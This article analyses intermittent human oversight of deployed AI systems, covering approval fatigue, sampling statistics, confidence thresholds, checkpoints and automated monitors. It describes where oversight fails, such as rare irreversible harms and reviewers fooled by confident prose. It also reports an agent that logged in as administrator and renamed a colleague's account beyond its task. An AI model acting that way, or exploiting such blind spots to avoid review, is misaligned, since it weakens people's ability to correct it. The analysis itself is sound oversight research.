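# Intermittent human oversight of deployed AI systems

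## What intermittent human oversight is

Intermittent human oversight means that people review some, but not all, of the decisions a deployed AI system makes. A decision here is any single output or action with a consequence, such as a reply to a customer, a suspected haemorrhage marked on a head scan, or a command that a coding assistant runs on someone's computer. The review may happen before or after the decision takes effect. The person who judges the decision is the reviewer, also called the "supervisor" or "overseer" in parts of the literature.

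The usual reason for overseeing an AI system intermittently is the volume of its actions. A learned system, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules, can act many thousands of times a day. A staff large enough to check each action carefully would often cost more than the system saves. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act nevertheless requires natural persons to oversee high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law call for it. The paper assesses the effectiveness of oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The definition does not require a person to see every decision, but a person's mere presence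 does not satisfy it if that person averts no harm.

### Before, during and after the action

Under approval before each action, the system proposes and nothing happens until a person agrees. Engineers call this having a human "in the loop". Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, worked this way by default when the company published *How we built Claude Code auto mode*: it asked the user before it ran a command or modified a file. (An agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages.)

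A person "on the loop" lets the system act, watches it, and can interrupt it. This works only if the person understands what is happening and can react before the damage occurs. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) gives the control of a car's fuel injection as an example that is too fast for a person to oversee this way. Its other example is a language model changing the code of a complex program. A person may have plenty of time to watch the changes but still learn little, because even the program's own developers often do not understand what a change will do.

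In sampled review, a person reads a selection of decisions that have already taken effect. Manheim and Homewood call this "human after the loop". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a related category, the human "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. The two are easy to confuse, but a reviewer might read 200 individual decisions while a manager reads a monthly error rate, and the accuracy of that rate depends on the individual reviews.

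In practice people mix these forms. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who use coding agents at work, 12 of them fellow Microsoft employees. The developers configured an agent before giving it a task, worked out a plan with it, monitored it in real time and reviewed its finished work. Configuring and planning can prevent errors, but they do not count as review of a decision because no decision has been made yet.

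Users also move from one form of oversight to another as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this share exceeds 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar span of experience, the share of turns that users interrupt rises from 5% to around 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work between the agent's start and its stop. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving to watching. That is plausible, but an interruption is weak evidence that the user caught an error. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, hanging or excessive (17%). The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many bad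 actions happened while nobody was watching.

### How approval of every action becomes intermittent

Approval before each action gives complete review only if people read what they approve. Anthropic uses the term approval fatigue for the way Claude Code users stop paying close attention after clicking "approve" many times. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of prompts, though a high rate alone does not prove inattention, because most of the commands are probably safe.

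Suppose a developer receives 200 approval prompts in a day, reads 20 and approves the rest without reading them. The log shows 200 human approvals and does not record which prompts the developer read. This is in effect intermittent oversight, but it is worse in one respect than a designed sampling scheme, because nobody can later use the log to work out an error rate or establish whether the developer read the dangerous prompts or the trivial ones.

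Some approval steps never provide real oversight. Manheim and Homewood describe processes in which a person's job is to approve a decision the computer has already made, in a system not designed to respect that person's judgment. They call this a veneer of oversight on an automated process.

The length of a task has a similar effect. On Anthropic's public programming interface, which other companies use to build their own agents, 87% of tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that step-by-step approval becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who grant agents more independence. Whatever the reason, people review less on the tasks where mistakes are presumably harder to spot. Some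 of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated passing tests as a guarantee that agent-written code was correct, instead of reading it.

### What a review can do

A review can correct the case at hand. For example, a radiologist who notices an error in an AI-written report can fix it for that patient. A reviewer can refuse or amend an action before it happens, but correcting it afterwards depends on whether anyone can still undo the result. In an example from Manheim and Homewood, a bank can reverse a fraudulent payment that it discovers in time. Nobody can recall an email after a customer has read it. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the tool calls on its public interface are irreversible. This is encouraging for review after the fact, although reversibility doesn't reduce the harm if nobody notices the action.

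Reviews also help estimate how often the system fails. One wrong report means little, but forty in a thousand may justify withdrawing the system or restricting its use. Gaube and colleagues class this as systemic oversight, in which people examine behaviour over many tasks, for instance to detect a gradual decline in accuracy or unequal treatment of groups, which no single decision would reveal. The organisation must know how it chose the decisions to review for the estimate to hold. If reviewers see only decisions that already looked suspicious, they will correct more errors per hour, but the error rate they find will not be the system's overall error rate.

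Finally, developers can use the reviewers' judgments to retrain the system, so that a judgment about one decision influences many later ones. The AI researcher Paul Christiano's counterfactual loop, in which the system always acts on its prediction of a reviewer's judgment and a person gives one only in randomly chosen cases, relies almost entirely on this effect. Training also makes a reviewer's mistake more serious, because a wrong verdict may teach the system to repeat the error rather than spoil only the case being corrected.

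### The basic measures and a running example

Four quantities describe most of what matters about a review scheme:

- Coverage is the share of decisions that a person reviews. Many organisations also run an automated monitor, a classifier or language model that reads decisions and blocks them or passes suspicious ones to a person. The share that a monitor reads is a separate figure and does not count towards coverage.
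- The base rate is the share of all decisions that are in fact harmful or wrong.
- Sensitivity is the probability that a reviewer flags a decision that is in fact harmful or wrong.
- Specificity is the probability that a reviewer passes a decision that is in fact acceptable.

In a hypothetical example, a system makes 100,000 decisions a day and a team of reviewers reads 200 of them, so coverage is 0.2%. If 100 of the day's decisions are harmful, the base rate of harm is 0.1%. Reading every decision would take a team 500 times as large.

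Even that team would raise mostly false alarms, because so few of the decisions are harmful. Suppose the reviewers had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, which would be respectable for a person. If they read all 100,000 decisions, they would flag 80 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 of the 99,900 acceptable ones, so about 93% of their flags would be wrong.

When no better metric is available, Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying coverage (the share of decisions reviewed), detection (the share of failures that reviewers detect) and remediation (the share of detected failures that are then corrected). If the actual team picks its 200 decisions at random, has the same 80% sensitivity, and reverses every harmful decision it flags, the product is 0.002 × 0.8 × 1, or 0.16%. Out of 100 harmful decisions a day, the team would correct 0.16 on average, or roughly one every six days. At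 this coverage, random review is nearly useless for correcting individual cases. Unless the team finds a better way to choose which decisions to read, the expense can be justified only by what the review reveals about the system or contributes to training.

A sensitivity of 80% can also result from two very different kinds of error. If reviewers read 100 harmful decisions and miss 20 at random, through haste or lapses of attention, a second reader with the same sensitivity will catch about 16 of the 20. With enough readers per decision, about 80% of the verdicts on each one will be flags. But if the 20 are all wrong answers in confident, polished prose, and every reviewer finds such prose convincing, additional readers will catch none of them. This second kind of error is called supervisor bias. It leans in one direction, so it does not cancel when an organisation averages many judgments.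 Manheim and Homewood draw a similar distinction between merely fallible reviewers, whom further review can help, and those it cannot help because they lack the understanding to recognise a type of failure.

### How common the arrangement is

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is the best available survey of practice. It received 306 valid responses from people who build agents, and its main results are based on 86 systems in production or pilot use and 20 interview-based case studies. It found that 68% of deployed agents execute at most ten steps before human intervention and 74% depend primarily on human evaluation, which suggests that frequent human involvement is normal.

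The survey questions were optional, and only 60 respondents answered the one on steps, so 68% represents about 41 systems. Pan and colleagues asked how many steps could run "until user input is required". The lowest options were "four or fewer", which 47% chose, and "ten or fewer". User input may be an approval or just the next instruction, and a person who steps in after the tenth action may look only at the result, not at the earlier actions. The figure therefore puts an upper limit on how long an agent runs alone, but doesn't measure how much of its work a person reviews.

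The 74% figure represents 23 systems out of 31 answers. Respondents ticked every method that gave them confidence in the quality of their system's output. The human methods listed included expert review, crowdsourced ratings and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail). Human evaluation was the most common method, ahead of checks by another model (52%) and rule-based checks (42%). But the question did not ask which method respondents relied on most, so the answers do not show that they relied "primarily" on human evaluation.

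In the interview case studies, every team that used a language model to judge outputs also used human review. The judge scored its confidence in each response. Teams sent low-confidence responses to experts and continued to check random samples of the high-confidence ones. Pan and colleagues cite an insurance-claims system and an assistant for cloud engineers as examples.

Pan and colleagues ran the survey from July to October 2025 and recruited largely through agent-building events and their own professional networks. They caution against treating the results as fixed estimates of prevalence. Agents have also changed since then. In Claude Code, the longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, although the median stayed at around 45 seconds. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default on several of its plans.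 In this mode, the agent can proceed without prompting the user for each action.

Consistent with the survey, Anthropic found that 73% of a sample of nearly a million tool calls from its public interface appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Its model, Claude, classified the calls using the context visible in the traffic. The figure may be too low, because customers can review an agent's work downstream, where Anthropic cannot observe it. It may also be too high as a measure of how often people read what they approve, since a person who approves an action without looking at it is still in the loop in some way.

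## What a random sample of decisions can reveal

A simple random sample gives every decision the same chance of review, so the share of harmful decisions in the sample is a fair estimate of the share among all the system's decisions. But when harm is rare, reviewers spend nearly all their time on harmless decisions.

### The chance of catching anything

Write p for the base rate and s for the reviewers' sensitivity. A randomly chosen decision is harmful with probability p, and a reviewer who reads a harmful decision flags it with probability s, so one review catches a harmful decision with probability ps. If the reviews are independent, the probability that n of them all fail to catch one is (1 − ps)ⁿ. The probability of at least one catch is therefore:

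1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ

In the running example, 100 of a day's 100,000 decisions are harmful (p = 0.001) and the team reads 200. Perfect reviewers (s = 1) would catch at least one harmful decision on 18% of days. Reviewers who recognise only half of the harmful decisions they read (s = 0.5) would catch one on 9.5% of days. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, the team would need to review 2,995 decisions (15 days' work) if s = 1, or 5,990 (30 days' work) if s = 0.5.

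Veterinary researchers use the same formula to judge whether a survey of animals would have found a disease if it were present. *Combining information from surveys of several species* applies it to a tapeworm in Sweden, Finland and mainland Norway, using the test's sensitivity instead of the reviewer's.

The formula assumes that reviews are drawn from an infinite supply of decisions. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, give the exact version for a finite set in which no item is drawn twice. For 200 reviews out of 100,000 decisions, the two versions differ by about 0.02 percentage points. The size of the system therefore hardly affects the number of reviews needed. At the same base rate, a system that makes ten million decisions a day needs the same 2,995 reviews. Karamuk and colleagues also point out that their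 formula gives the chance of selecting a bad item, which equals the chance of detecting it only if the reviewer recognises the defect, so the formula used here includes s.

### What a clean sample rules out

If perfect reviewers read n decisions and find no harm, the system could still be harmful at a low rate. The highest plausible rate is the value of p at which a sample of n decisions would contain no harm only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons reading reports of operations with no complications.

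Finding no harm in 200 reviews in a day is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.5%, or 1,500 harmful decisions a day, compared with 100 in the running example. If reviewers recognise only a share s of the harmful decisions they read, the upper limit after n reviews is 3/(ns). With 200 reviews and half of the harm recognised, the limit is 3%.

In *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), each robot skill had to complete 100 trial episodes without a safety abort, such as dropping an object or leaving the workspace. A skill that aborts 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing that test. Of the seven skills with clean records, one later aborted in use. The paper puts the upper limit on the abort rate after 100 clean episodes at 3.6% instead of 3%, because it uses a two-sided interval, which is slightly more cautious.

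The 95% means that if the failure rate were 3/n or higher, a clean sample would occur at most 5% of the time. People often misread it as a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/n, and *Monitoring of chronic wasting disease (CWD) (IV)*, a European report on a disease of deer, words its clean results in roughly that way. That probability would require a prior, an estimate of the failure rate from before the sample, perhaps based on tests of the system or experience with similar ones. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for stating the prior openly. It warns that using a cautious upper limit in later calculations can backfire. For example, if one system has 200 clean reviews and another has 2,000, their limits are 1.5% and 0.15%. A manager who put those limits into a cost comparison would treat the first system as failing ten times as often, when the only known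 difference is the number of reviews.

### How much harm comes before the first catch

The team catches a given harmful decision with probability coverage × sensitivity. If this probability is the same for every harmful decision, the expected number of harmful decisions up to and including the first one caught is:

1/(coverage × sensitivity)

With coverage of 0.2% and s = 0.5, the first catch comes after 1,000 harmful decisions on average, or ten days at 100 harmful decisions a day. Half the time it comes within about 700 harmful decisions, but one time in twenty it takes about 3,000 or more. If the team reads yesterday's log instead of today's, about 100 more harmful decisions occur before anyone can respond.

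The base rate does not appear in the formula, so if the failure were ten times rarer, the expected number of harmful decisions before the first catch would still be 1,000, but they would take 100 days to accumulate. If the system instead made a million decisions a day at the original base rate and the team still read 200, the first catch would still come after ten days on average, because reviewers would meet harmful decisions as often as before. But coverage would fall to 0.02%, so 10,000 harmful decisions would happen in those ten days. A company that keeps its review team the same size while its product grows tenfold will see no change in its review results, although each fault will do ten times the damage before reviewers find it.

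### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

False alarms do not affect the calculations above, but they do affect estimates of the base rate. With s = 0.5 and the specificity of 0.99 from the earlier example, reviewers will correctly flag 0.05% of all decisions and wrongly flag 0.999%. The total, 1.05%, is about ten times the true rate of harm, and only about 5% of the flags are correct. A team reading 200 decisions a day would raise roughly two flags a day and one correct flag every ten days.

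Reducing false alarms would help more than improving sensitivity. Perfect sensitivity would raise the share of correct flags from 5% to 9%, whereas cutting false alarms from one in a hundred to one in a thousand would raise it to 33%. *The First Positive* gives a more extreme example, a medical test for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. The test gives a false positive for one in 13,000 healthy people, so 4.9% of positive results are correct if it never misses a case and 4.5% if it misses a tenth of them.

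The standard correction comes from Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen's paper *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). Write f for the share of decisions that reviewers flag and c for their specificity. The flags consist of harmful decisions caught and acceptable decisions wrongly flagged, so f = ps + (1 − p)(1 − c). Solving for p gives:

p = (f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

With f = 0.01049, s = 0.5 and c = 0.99, this returns the true base rate of 0.1%. But nobody knows c exactly. The table keeps the flag rate and sensitivity fixed and varies the assumed specificity.

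| Assumed specificity | Implied base rate | Implied harmful decisions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 98.9% | −0.1% | impossible |
| 99.0% | 0.1% | 100 |
| 99.1% | 0.3% | 300 |
| 99.5% | 1.1% | 1,100 |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the specificity can triple the estimate or push it below zero. Sensitivity matters much less: if specificity stays at 99%, any sensitivity between 30% and 90% gives an estimated base rate between 0.06% and 0.17%.

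Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to language models that grade other models' answers. They measure the grader's sensitivity and specificity on a calibration set, a collection of answers that people have also graded. For human reviewers the calibration set has to come from somewhere better than an ordinary review, such as a panel of experts with plenty of time. If the set contains m₁ harmful decisions and m₀ acceptable ones, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately:

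[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − p)² c(1 − c)/m₀ + p² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

The specificity term has weight (1 − p)², which is nearly 1 when harm is rare, while the sensitivity term has weight p², which is one millionth in the running example. With a month of 6,000 reviews and a calibration set of 500 acceptable and 100 harmful decisions, the estimate of 0.1% has a margin of roughly ±1.9 percentage points, and over 90% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the specificity. Even if the specificity were known exactly, the margin would still be about half a percentage point, or five times the quantity being estimated. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator, s + c − 1, is small, as it is when flags do little to separate harmful decisions from acceptable ones.

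Epidemiologists faced the same problem early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Researchers in Santa Clara County, California, tested 3,330 people for antibodies and found 50 positive, or 1.5%. The test had also given 2 positive results in 401 control samples without antibodies. That is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 1.8%, so false positives alone could explain all 50. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) judged the study inconclusive for this reason and found that the test's sensitivity made no difference between 80% and 95%. *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020) widened the researchers' interval from 0.7–1.8% to 0.3–2.4%, mostly by allowing the test's accuracy to vary between laboratories. Reviewers' accuracy may well vary between people and shifts too.

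Evaluations of AI systems have produced impossible figures. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a language model to check whether the titles that other models recommended existed in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, the specificity estimate was based on three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had a better calibration set, in which a classifier passed 91 of 94 negative examples. But the corrected estimate is set to zero whenever the classifier flags less than 3.2% of cases, so the method cannot measure a harm as rare as the one in the running example.

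The correction fails completely when f is zero, because the formula then gives zero or a negative number whatever the values of s and c. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, used simulated conversations to study a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automated gate flagged none of 100 conversations in which human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. The gate was unusual in reacting only to crashes and a few fixed checks, but a person who approves everything without reading it leaves the same kind of record.

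Having an expert examine every flagged decision is easier than measuring specificity to several decimal places. In the running example, this adds about two cases a day. If the expert always judges them correctly, false alarms no longer affect the estimate, and a month of 6,000 reviews yields about three confirmed harmful decisions. With s = 0.5, three confirmed cases imply a base rate of 0.1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.02% to 0.29%. This is still imprecise, but far better than a margin of 1.9 percentage points. Because the expert sees only flagged decisions, the estimate still depends on knowing what share of harmful decisions the first reviewers miss.

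### Where the assumptions break down

The first formula assumes independent reviews. This holds when the team draws decisions one at a time from the whole day's log, even if harmful decisions come in clusters, but it fails when the team reads whole conversations. Suppose each conversation contains 20 decisions, either all harmful or all acceptable. Ten conversations still contain 200 decisions, but the chance that perfect reviewers catch any harm falls from 18% to 1%. A team may have good reason to accept this loss, since Zhang and colleagues found that many defects show only across several turns of a conversation. It should then calculate its margin of error from the number of conversations, not decisions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* similarly resamples whole scientific papers instead of single pairs of comments on them.

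Harmful decisions that cluster in time cause a different error. Suppose the system makes 3,000 harmful decisions on one day in 30 and none on the other days, which keeps the average at 100 a day. Perfect reviewers would almost certainly catch at least one on the bad day. But if the bad day comes last, the rule of three applied to the 5,800 reviews from the first 29 days gives an upper limit of 0.05%, half the true average. Because reviews from the same day are not independent, the sample is effectively 29 days, and the rule applied to days gives an upper limit of about one bad day in ten.

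The failure rate is also unlikely to stay stable if the developer keeps updating the software. Reviews from before an update provide little evidence about the system after it. If an update raised the base rate in the running example from 0.1% to 1%, reviewers with s = 0.5 would catch at least one harmful decision on 63% of days. But the number of flags would rise only from about two a day to three, which is well within ordinary daily variation. Unless someone examined the flags a second time, the team could easily mistake the increase for chance.

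The assumption of constant sensitivity causes the largest errors when it is false. Suppose that, because of supervisor bias, reviewers always recognise one type of harmful decision, which makes up half of the total, and never recognise the rest. The average sensitivity is still s = 0.5, and the chance of catching something on a given day is still 9.5%. If the developers then fix the type that reviewers recognise, fifty harmful decisions a day remain and reviewers flag none of them. The Rogan–Gladen correction with the old s = 0.5 then puts the base rate at approximately zero. Zhang and colleagues observed this kind of unevenness in an automated judge, which sometimes caught invented statistics but almost never detected when the agent lost track of an earlier proposal.

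Comparing two reviewers' flags gives a rough estimate of how much each misses. Zhang and colleagues had two people label the same 80 conversations independently. One flagged 15 as defective, and the other flagged 9, including 8 (53%) of those 15. If the second person also caught 53% of all the defective conversations, there were about 17 in total, one more than the two found together. If some defects are hard for anyone to see, the true number is higher, and the overlap does not reveal how much higher.

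Finally, the sample must be random. An organisation that draws its own sample can draw several and publish the best one. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that if 10 of 1,000 items are bad and auditors see a tenth of the items, a single random draw misses all the bad ones with probability 0.35. If the organisation secretly makes five draws, the probability that at least one misses them all is 0.88. To prevent this, they propose that the organisation cryptographically fix the set of items before a public source of random numbers selects which to reveal. This does not address decisions that the organisation left out of the set. A sample of cases that users chose to submit is not random either, and Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, note that statistical adjustment cannot correct that kind of selection without strong assumptions.

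### Frequent small failures and a single irreversible one

Random sampling works well for common errors that reviewers can recognise. Suppose a customer-service system gives a slightly wrong delivery date in 5% of its replies. Reviewers who made no mistakes and read 200 replies a day would measure the rate to within about 3 percentage points after one day and about 0.6 after a month. The monthly figure is precise enough to compare two versions of the system, and each wrong date does little harm while the team collects the data.

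Suppose that in one day the system makes a single harmful decision, which deletes a customer's only copy of some records. The chance that the team reads that decision is 0.2%, and with s = 0.5 the chance that it both reads the decision and recognises the harm is 0.1%. This chance rises only in proportion to the share of decisions the team reads. At a sampling rate of 10%, Karamuk and colleagues put the chance of selecting at least one of fifty bad items above 99%, but the chance of selecting a single bad item is 10%. Even with perfect reviewers, the team would have to read 95% of all decisions to have a 95% chance of catching one particular decision, and catching it after the deletion would not restore the records.

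Sampling also cannot show that such an event is rare enough to accept. If it happens once in ten million decisions, this system will cause one about every 100 days. To rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence, the team would have to review 30 million decisions without finding one, which would take more than 400 years. Preventing irreversible harm requires people to choose deliberately which actions need approval and to approve them before they happen. If 0.8% of this system's decisions were irreversible, the share that Anthropic estimated for tool calls on its public interface, people would have to approve 800 decisions a day, four times as many as the team now reads.

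## Choosing which decisions a person reviews

A team that reads 200 of 100,000 decisions can pick them at random, or by what is at stake, how confident the system is, or whether an automated monitor flags them. It can also place checks at set points in a task, or wait for the system to ask for review. Each of these alternatives to random sampling will find more harm per hour of review if the signal it relies on predicts harm well. They also make the total amount of harm harder to estimate.

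### Stakes and irreversibility

Many organisations keep a list of actions that always need approval, such as deleting data or sending money. The value of a review is roughly the probability that the decision is wrong, times the loss if it is, times the probability that the reviewer notices in time. Suppose one deletion in 10,000 is wrong, at a cost of €100,000, and one delivery date in 20 is wrong, at a cost of €2. A delivery date is 500 times as likely to be wrong, but checking a deletion is worth 100 times as much if reviewers are equally likely to notice either error in time.

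Such a list can greatly reduce the amount of reviewing, because most of an agent's steps change nothing outside its own workspace. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. The agent logged in to the company chat as an administrator, renamed that account "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and waited 81 turns for a reply. It took 98 actions during the run but made only two changes to outside systems, the renaming and the message. A person who approved only outside changes would have had two requests to read, and the first was plainly not part of the task.

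The rule fails if nobody foresaw the dangerous action, or if the stakes depend on facts that can't be seen from the action. Anthropic had Claude score the risk of nearly a million tool calls from 1 to 10, but the company could not tell whether the financial trades among them were real or simulated. It also believed that many of the apparent data thefts were security tests.

### The system's stated confidence

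If a system reports its confidence in each answer, people can review the answers with the lowest confidence. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured how much review this takes. They used 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each of 16 AI systems gave an answer and a confidence as a percentage. Answers below a confidence threshold would go to a clinician, and the rest would be accepted without review.

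Write q for the share of verdicts that stand without review, a for the accuracy of those verdicts, and h for the share of reviewed cases that the clinician resolves correctly. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then:

R = qa + (1 − q)h

Chatrath and colleagues used half the cases to look for the threshold that needed the least review while keeping R at 81% or more, five points above their target of 76%. They then kept that threshold fixed and tested on the other half whether a 95% lower confidence limit for R was above 76%.

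Without review, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But meeting the target required reviewing 39.2% of cases for GPT-5.4 and only 29.6% for Sonnet 5. The difference came from how well each model's confidence figures separated right verdicts from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong verdict were picked at random, Sonnet 5's confidence figure was higher for the right one about 68% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 60% for GPT-5.4.

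These results assume that clinicians resolve 90% of the reviewed cases correctly, which the study did not measure. Sonnet 5 would still meet the target if the true figure were 68%, but GPT-5.4 would miss it if the figure were below about 81%. The 90% assumption could easily be too high, since clinicians would receive the cases that are hardest for the system, which may be hard for people too.

The ranking of systems at a single target is also noisy. Two other models, Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3, were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence values were more informative. But 61.9% of Qwen's cases needed review, compared with 33.9% of MiniMax's, because confidence values come in discrete steps and the nearest threshold available for Qwen was much stricter than necessary. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five different confidence values and could reach the target only if every case was reviewed.

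Under this rule, the clinician never sees confident errors. By the formula above, about 16% of the verdicts that skipped review under Sonnet 5's threshold were wrong. A team that relies on stated confidence therefore also needs to check a sample of the confident answers, as the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed do.

### Waiting for the system to ask

Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupt it. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 12% of stops were to request missing passwords or other access, and only 11% were to get approval or confirmation before an action. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

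A more basic weakness is that an agent that hasn't detected its own mistake has no reason to ask about it. Until the run ended, the agent that renamed the administrator's account kept reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

Users also decide when to check the system's work. Anthropic believes that experienced Claude Code users, who approve fewer actions and interrupt more often, direct their attention better. Use by its own staff is consistent with this. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the models and the product also improved over those months, so the staff may have had fewer mistakes to catch.

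The same habits could reflect reduced scrutiny. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway, so a rising interruption rate does not prove that they are watching more closely. Human involvement is also lower on complex tasks, and Anthropic's figures for it are upper limits, because the company checked Claude's classifications by hand and found that Claude had sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

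To find out which reading is right, someone would have to check a random sample of auto-approved sessions and compare the share of errors that new and experienced users had caught. People can often test code by running it, so the answer may differ outside programming. Anthropic expects the shift away from approvals to be slower, or to take another form, in fields where checking an output takes the same expertise as producing it.

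### Checkpoints within a task

A designer can instead set fixed points where an agent must stop for confirmation. Stopping after every action is the extreme case. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI tools, thinks that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will clearly not lead to safe behaviour. If a person checks only at the end, however, one early mistake can spoil all the work that follows.

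Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat the placement of checks as a scheduling problem. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents and saw a regular pattern. A person confirms the result and, if it is wrong, goes back through the record to find the first wrong step. The person then tells the agent how to correct that step and waits while it redoes the rest. Suppose the person has confirmed everything up to step i and will next check at step j. The expected time to finish the task is:

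T(i, j) = confirmation + P(no error) × T\*(j) + Σ P(first error at step m) × [diagnosis + correction + redoing steps m to j + T\*(m − 1)]

The sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j, and T\*(k) is the shortest expected time from step k to the end. A program can find the schedule that takes the least time by working backwards from the last step. In one example with five steps, the first two succeed 70% of the time and the others 85–90%. Once the person has confirmed step 1, the best schedule has checks after steps 2 and 3 and then none until the end.

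Zhou and colleagues tested the schedules on 48 people, who supervised simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Intermediate checks cut the average time per task by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them. The checks reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

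In real failures, errors seem to start early. Wang and colleagues had a language model trace 95 failed runs by teams of agents back to the first fault. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and its visible symptom was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, so a person checking during the run would often have had a chance to notice the error.

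The 13.54% saving probably does not apply to agents that rarely fail. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, and the schedules were designed for agents that would finish only about a third of tasks without one. With a reliable agent, nearly every intermediate check would take time and find nothing. The model measures only time, so deleting a file counts the same as choosing the wrong colour if both take equally long to redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest exploring mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy. Their model also assumes that people recognise an error when they look for it, but the eight people in the first study missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials.

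### Reading what a monitor flags

An automated monitor can check every decision and flag suspicious ones for people to review. In the running example, suppose a monitor flags 1,000 of the day's 100,000 decisions, including 80 of the 100 harmful ones. Then 8% of the flagged decisions are harmful, compared with 0.02% of the other 99,000. The team randomly selects 150 flagged decisions and 50 unflagged ones for its 200 reviews.

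On average, the reviewers see 150 × 0.08 = 12 harmful decisions among the flagged and 50 × 20/99,000 ≈ 0.01 among the unflagged. A random sample of 200 would contain 0.2, so the monitor lets reviewers see about sixty times as many harmful decisions with the same number of reviews. Even with a sensitivity of 50%, reviewers would catch about six harmful decisions a day, compared with one every ten days under random sampling.

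The reviewed sample overstates the error rate, since 12 of its 200 decisions (6%) were harmful and the true rate is 0.1%. The standard correction is inverse-probability weighting, which counts each harmful decision found as one divided by its probability of selection. A flagged decision had a 150 in 1,000 chance of review, so each harmful one that reviewers find counts as 6.67. An unflagged decision had a 50 in 99,000 chance, so each harmful one counts as 1,980.

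Finding 12 harmful decisions in the sample of flagged decisions gives an estimate of 12 × 6.67 = 80, which is correct for that group. The 20 harmful decisions among the unflagged are harder to estimate. On about 99 days in 100, the sample contains none of them, and the estimate for the whole system is around 80. On the remaining day it contains one, and the estimate jumps to around 2,060. The long-run average is 100, the correct total, but any one day's estimate either leaves out the harmful decisions the monitor missed or overstates their number about a hundredfold.

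The table compares three ways to use 200 reviews, assuming reviewers make no mistakes. The true number of harmful decisions a day is 100, and the last column gives the standard deviation of the estimate of that number.

| Flagged decisions read | Unflagged decisions read | Harmful decisions met a day | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distinction made | No distinction made | 0.2 | 223 |
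| 150 | 50 | 12 | 200 |
| 32 | 168 | 2.6 | 118 |

Concentrating reviews on flagged decisions hardly improves the estimate. The split of the 200 reviews in the last row gives the most precise estimate, but it loses more than three-quarters of the finds.

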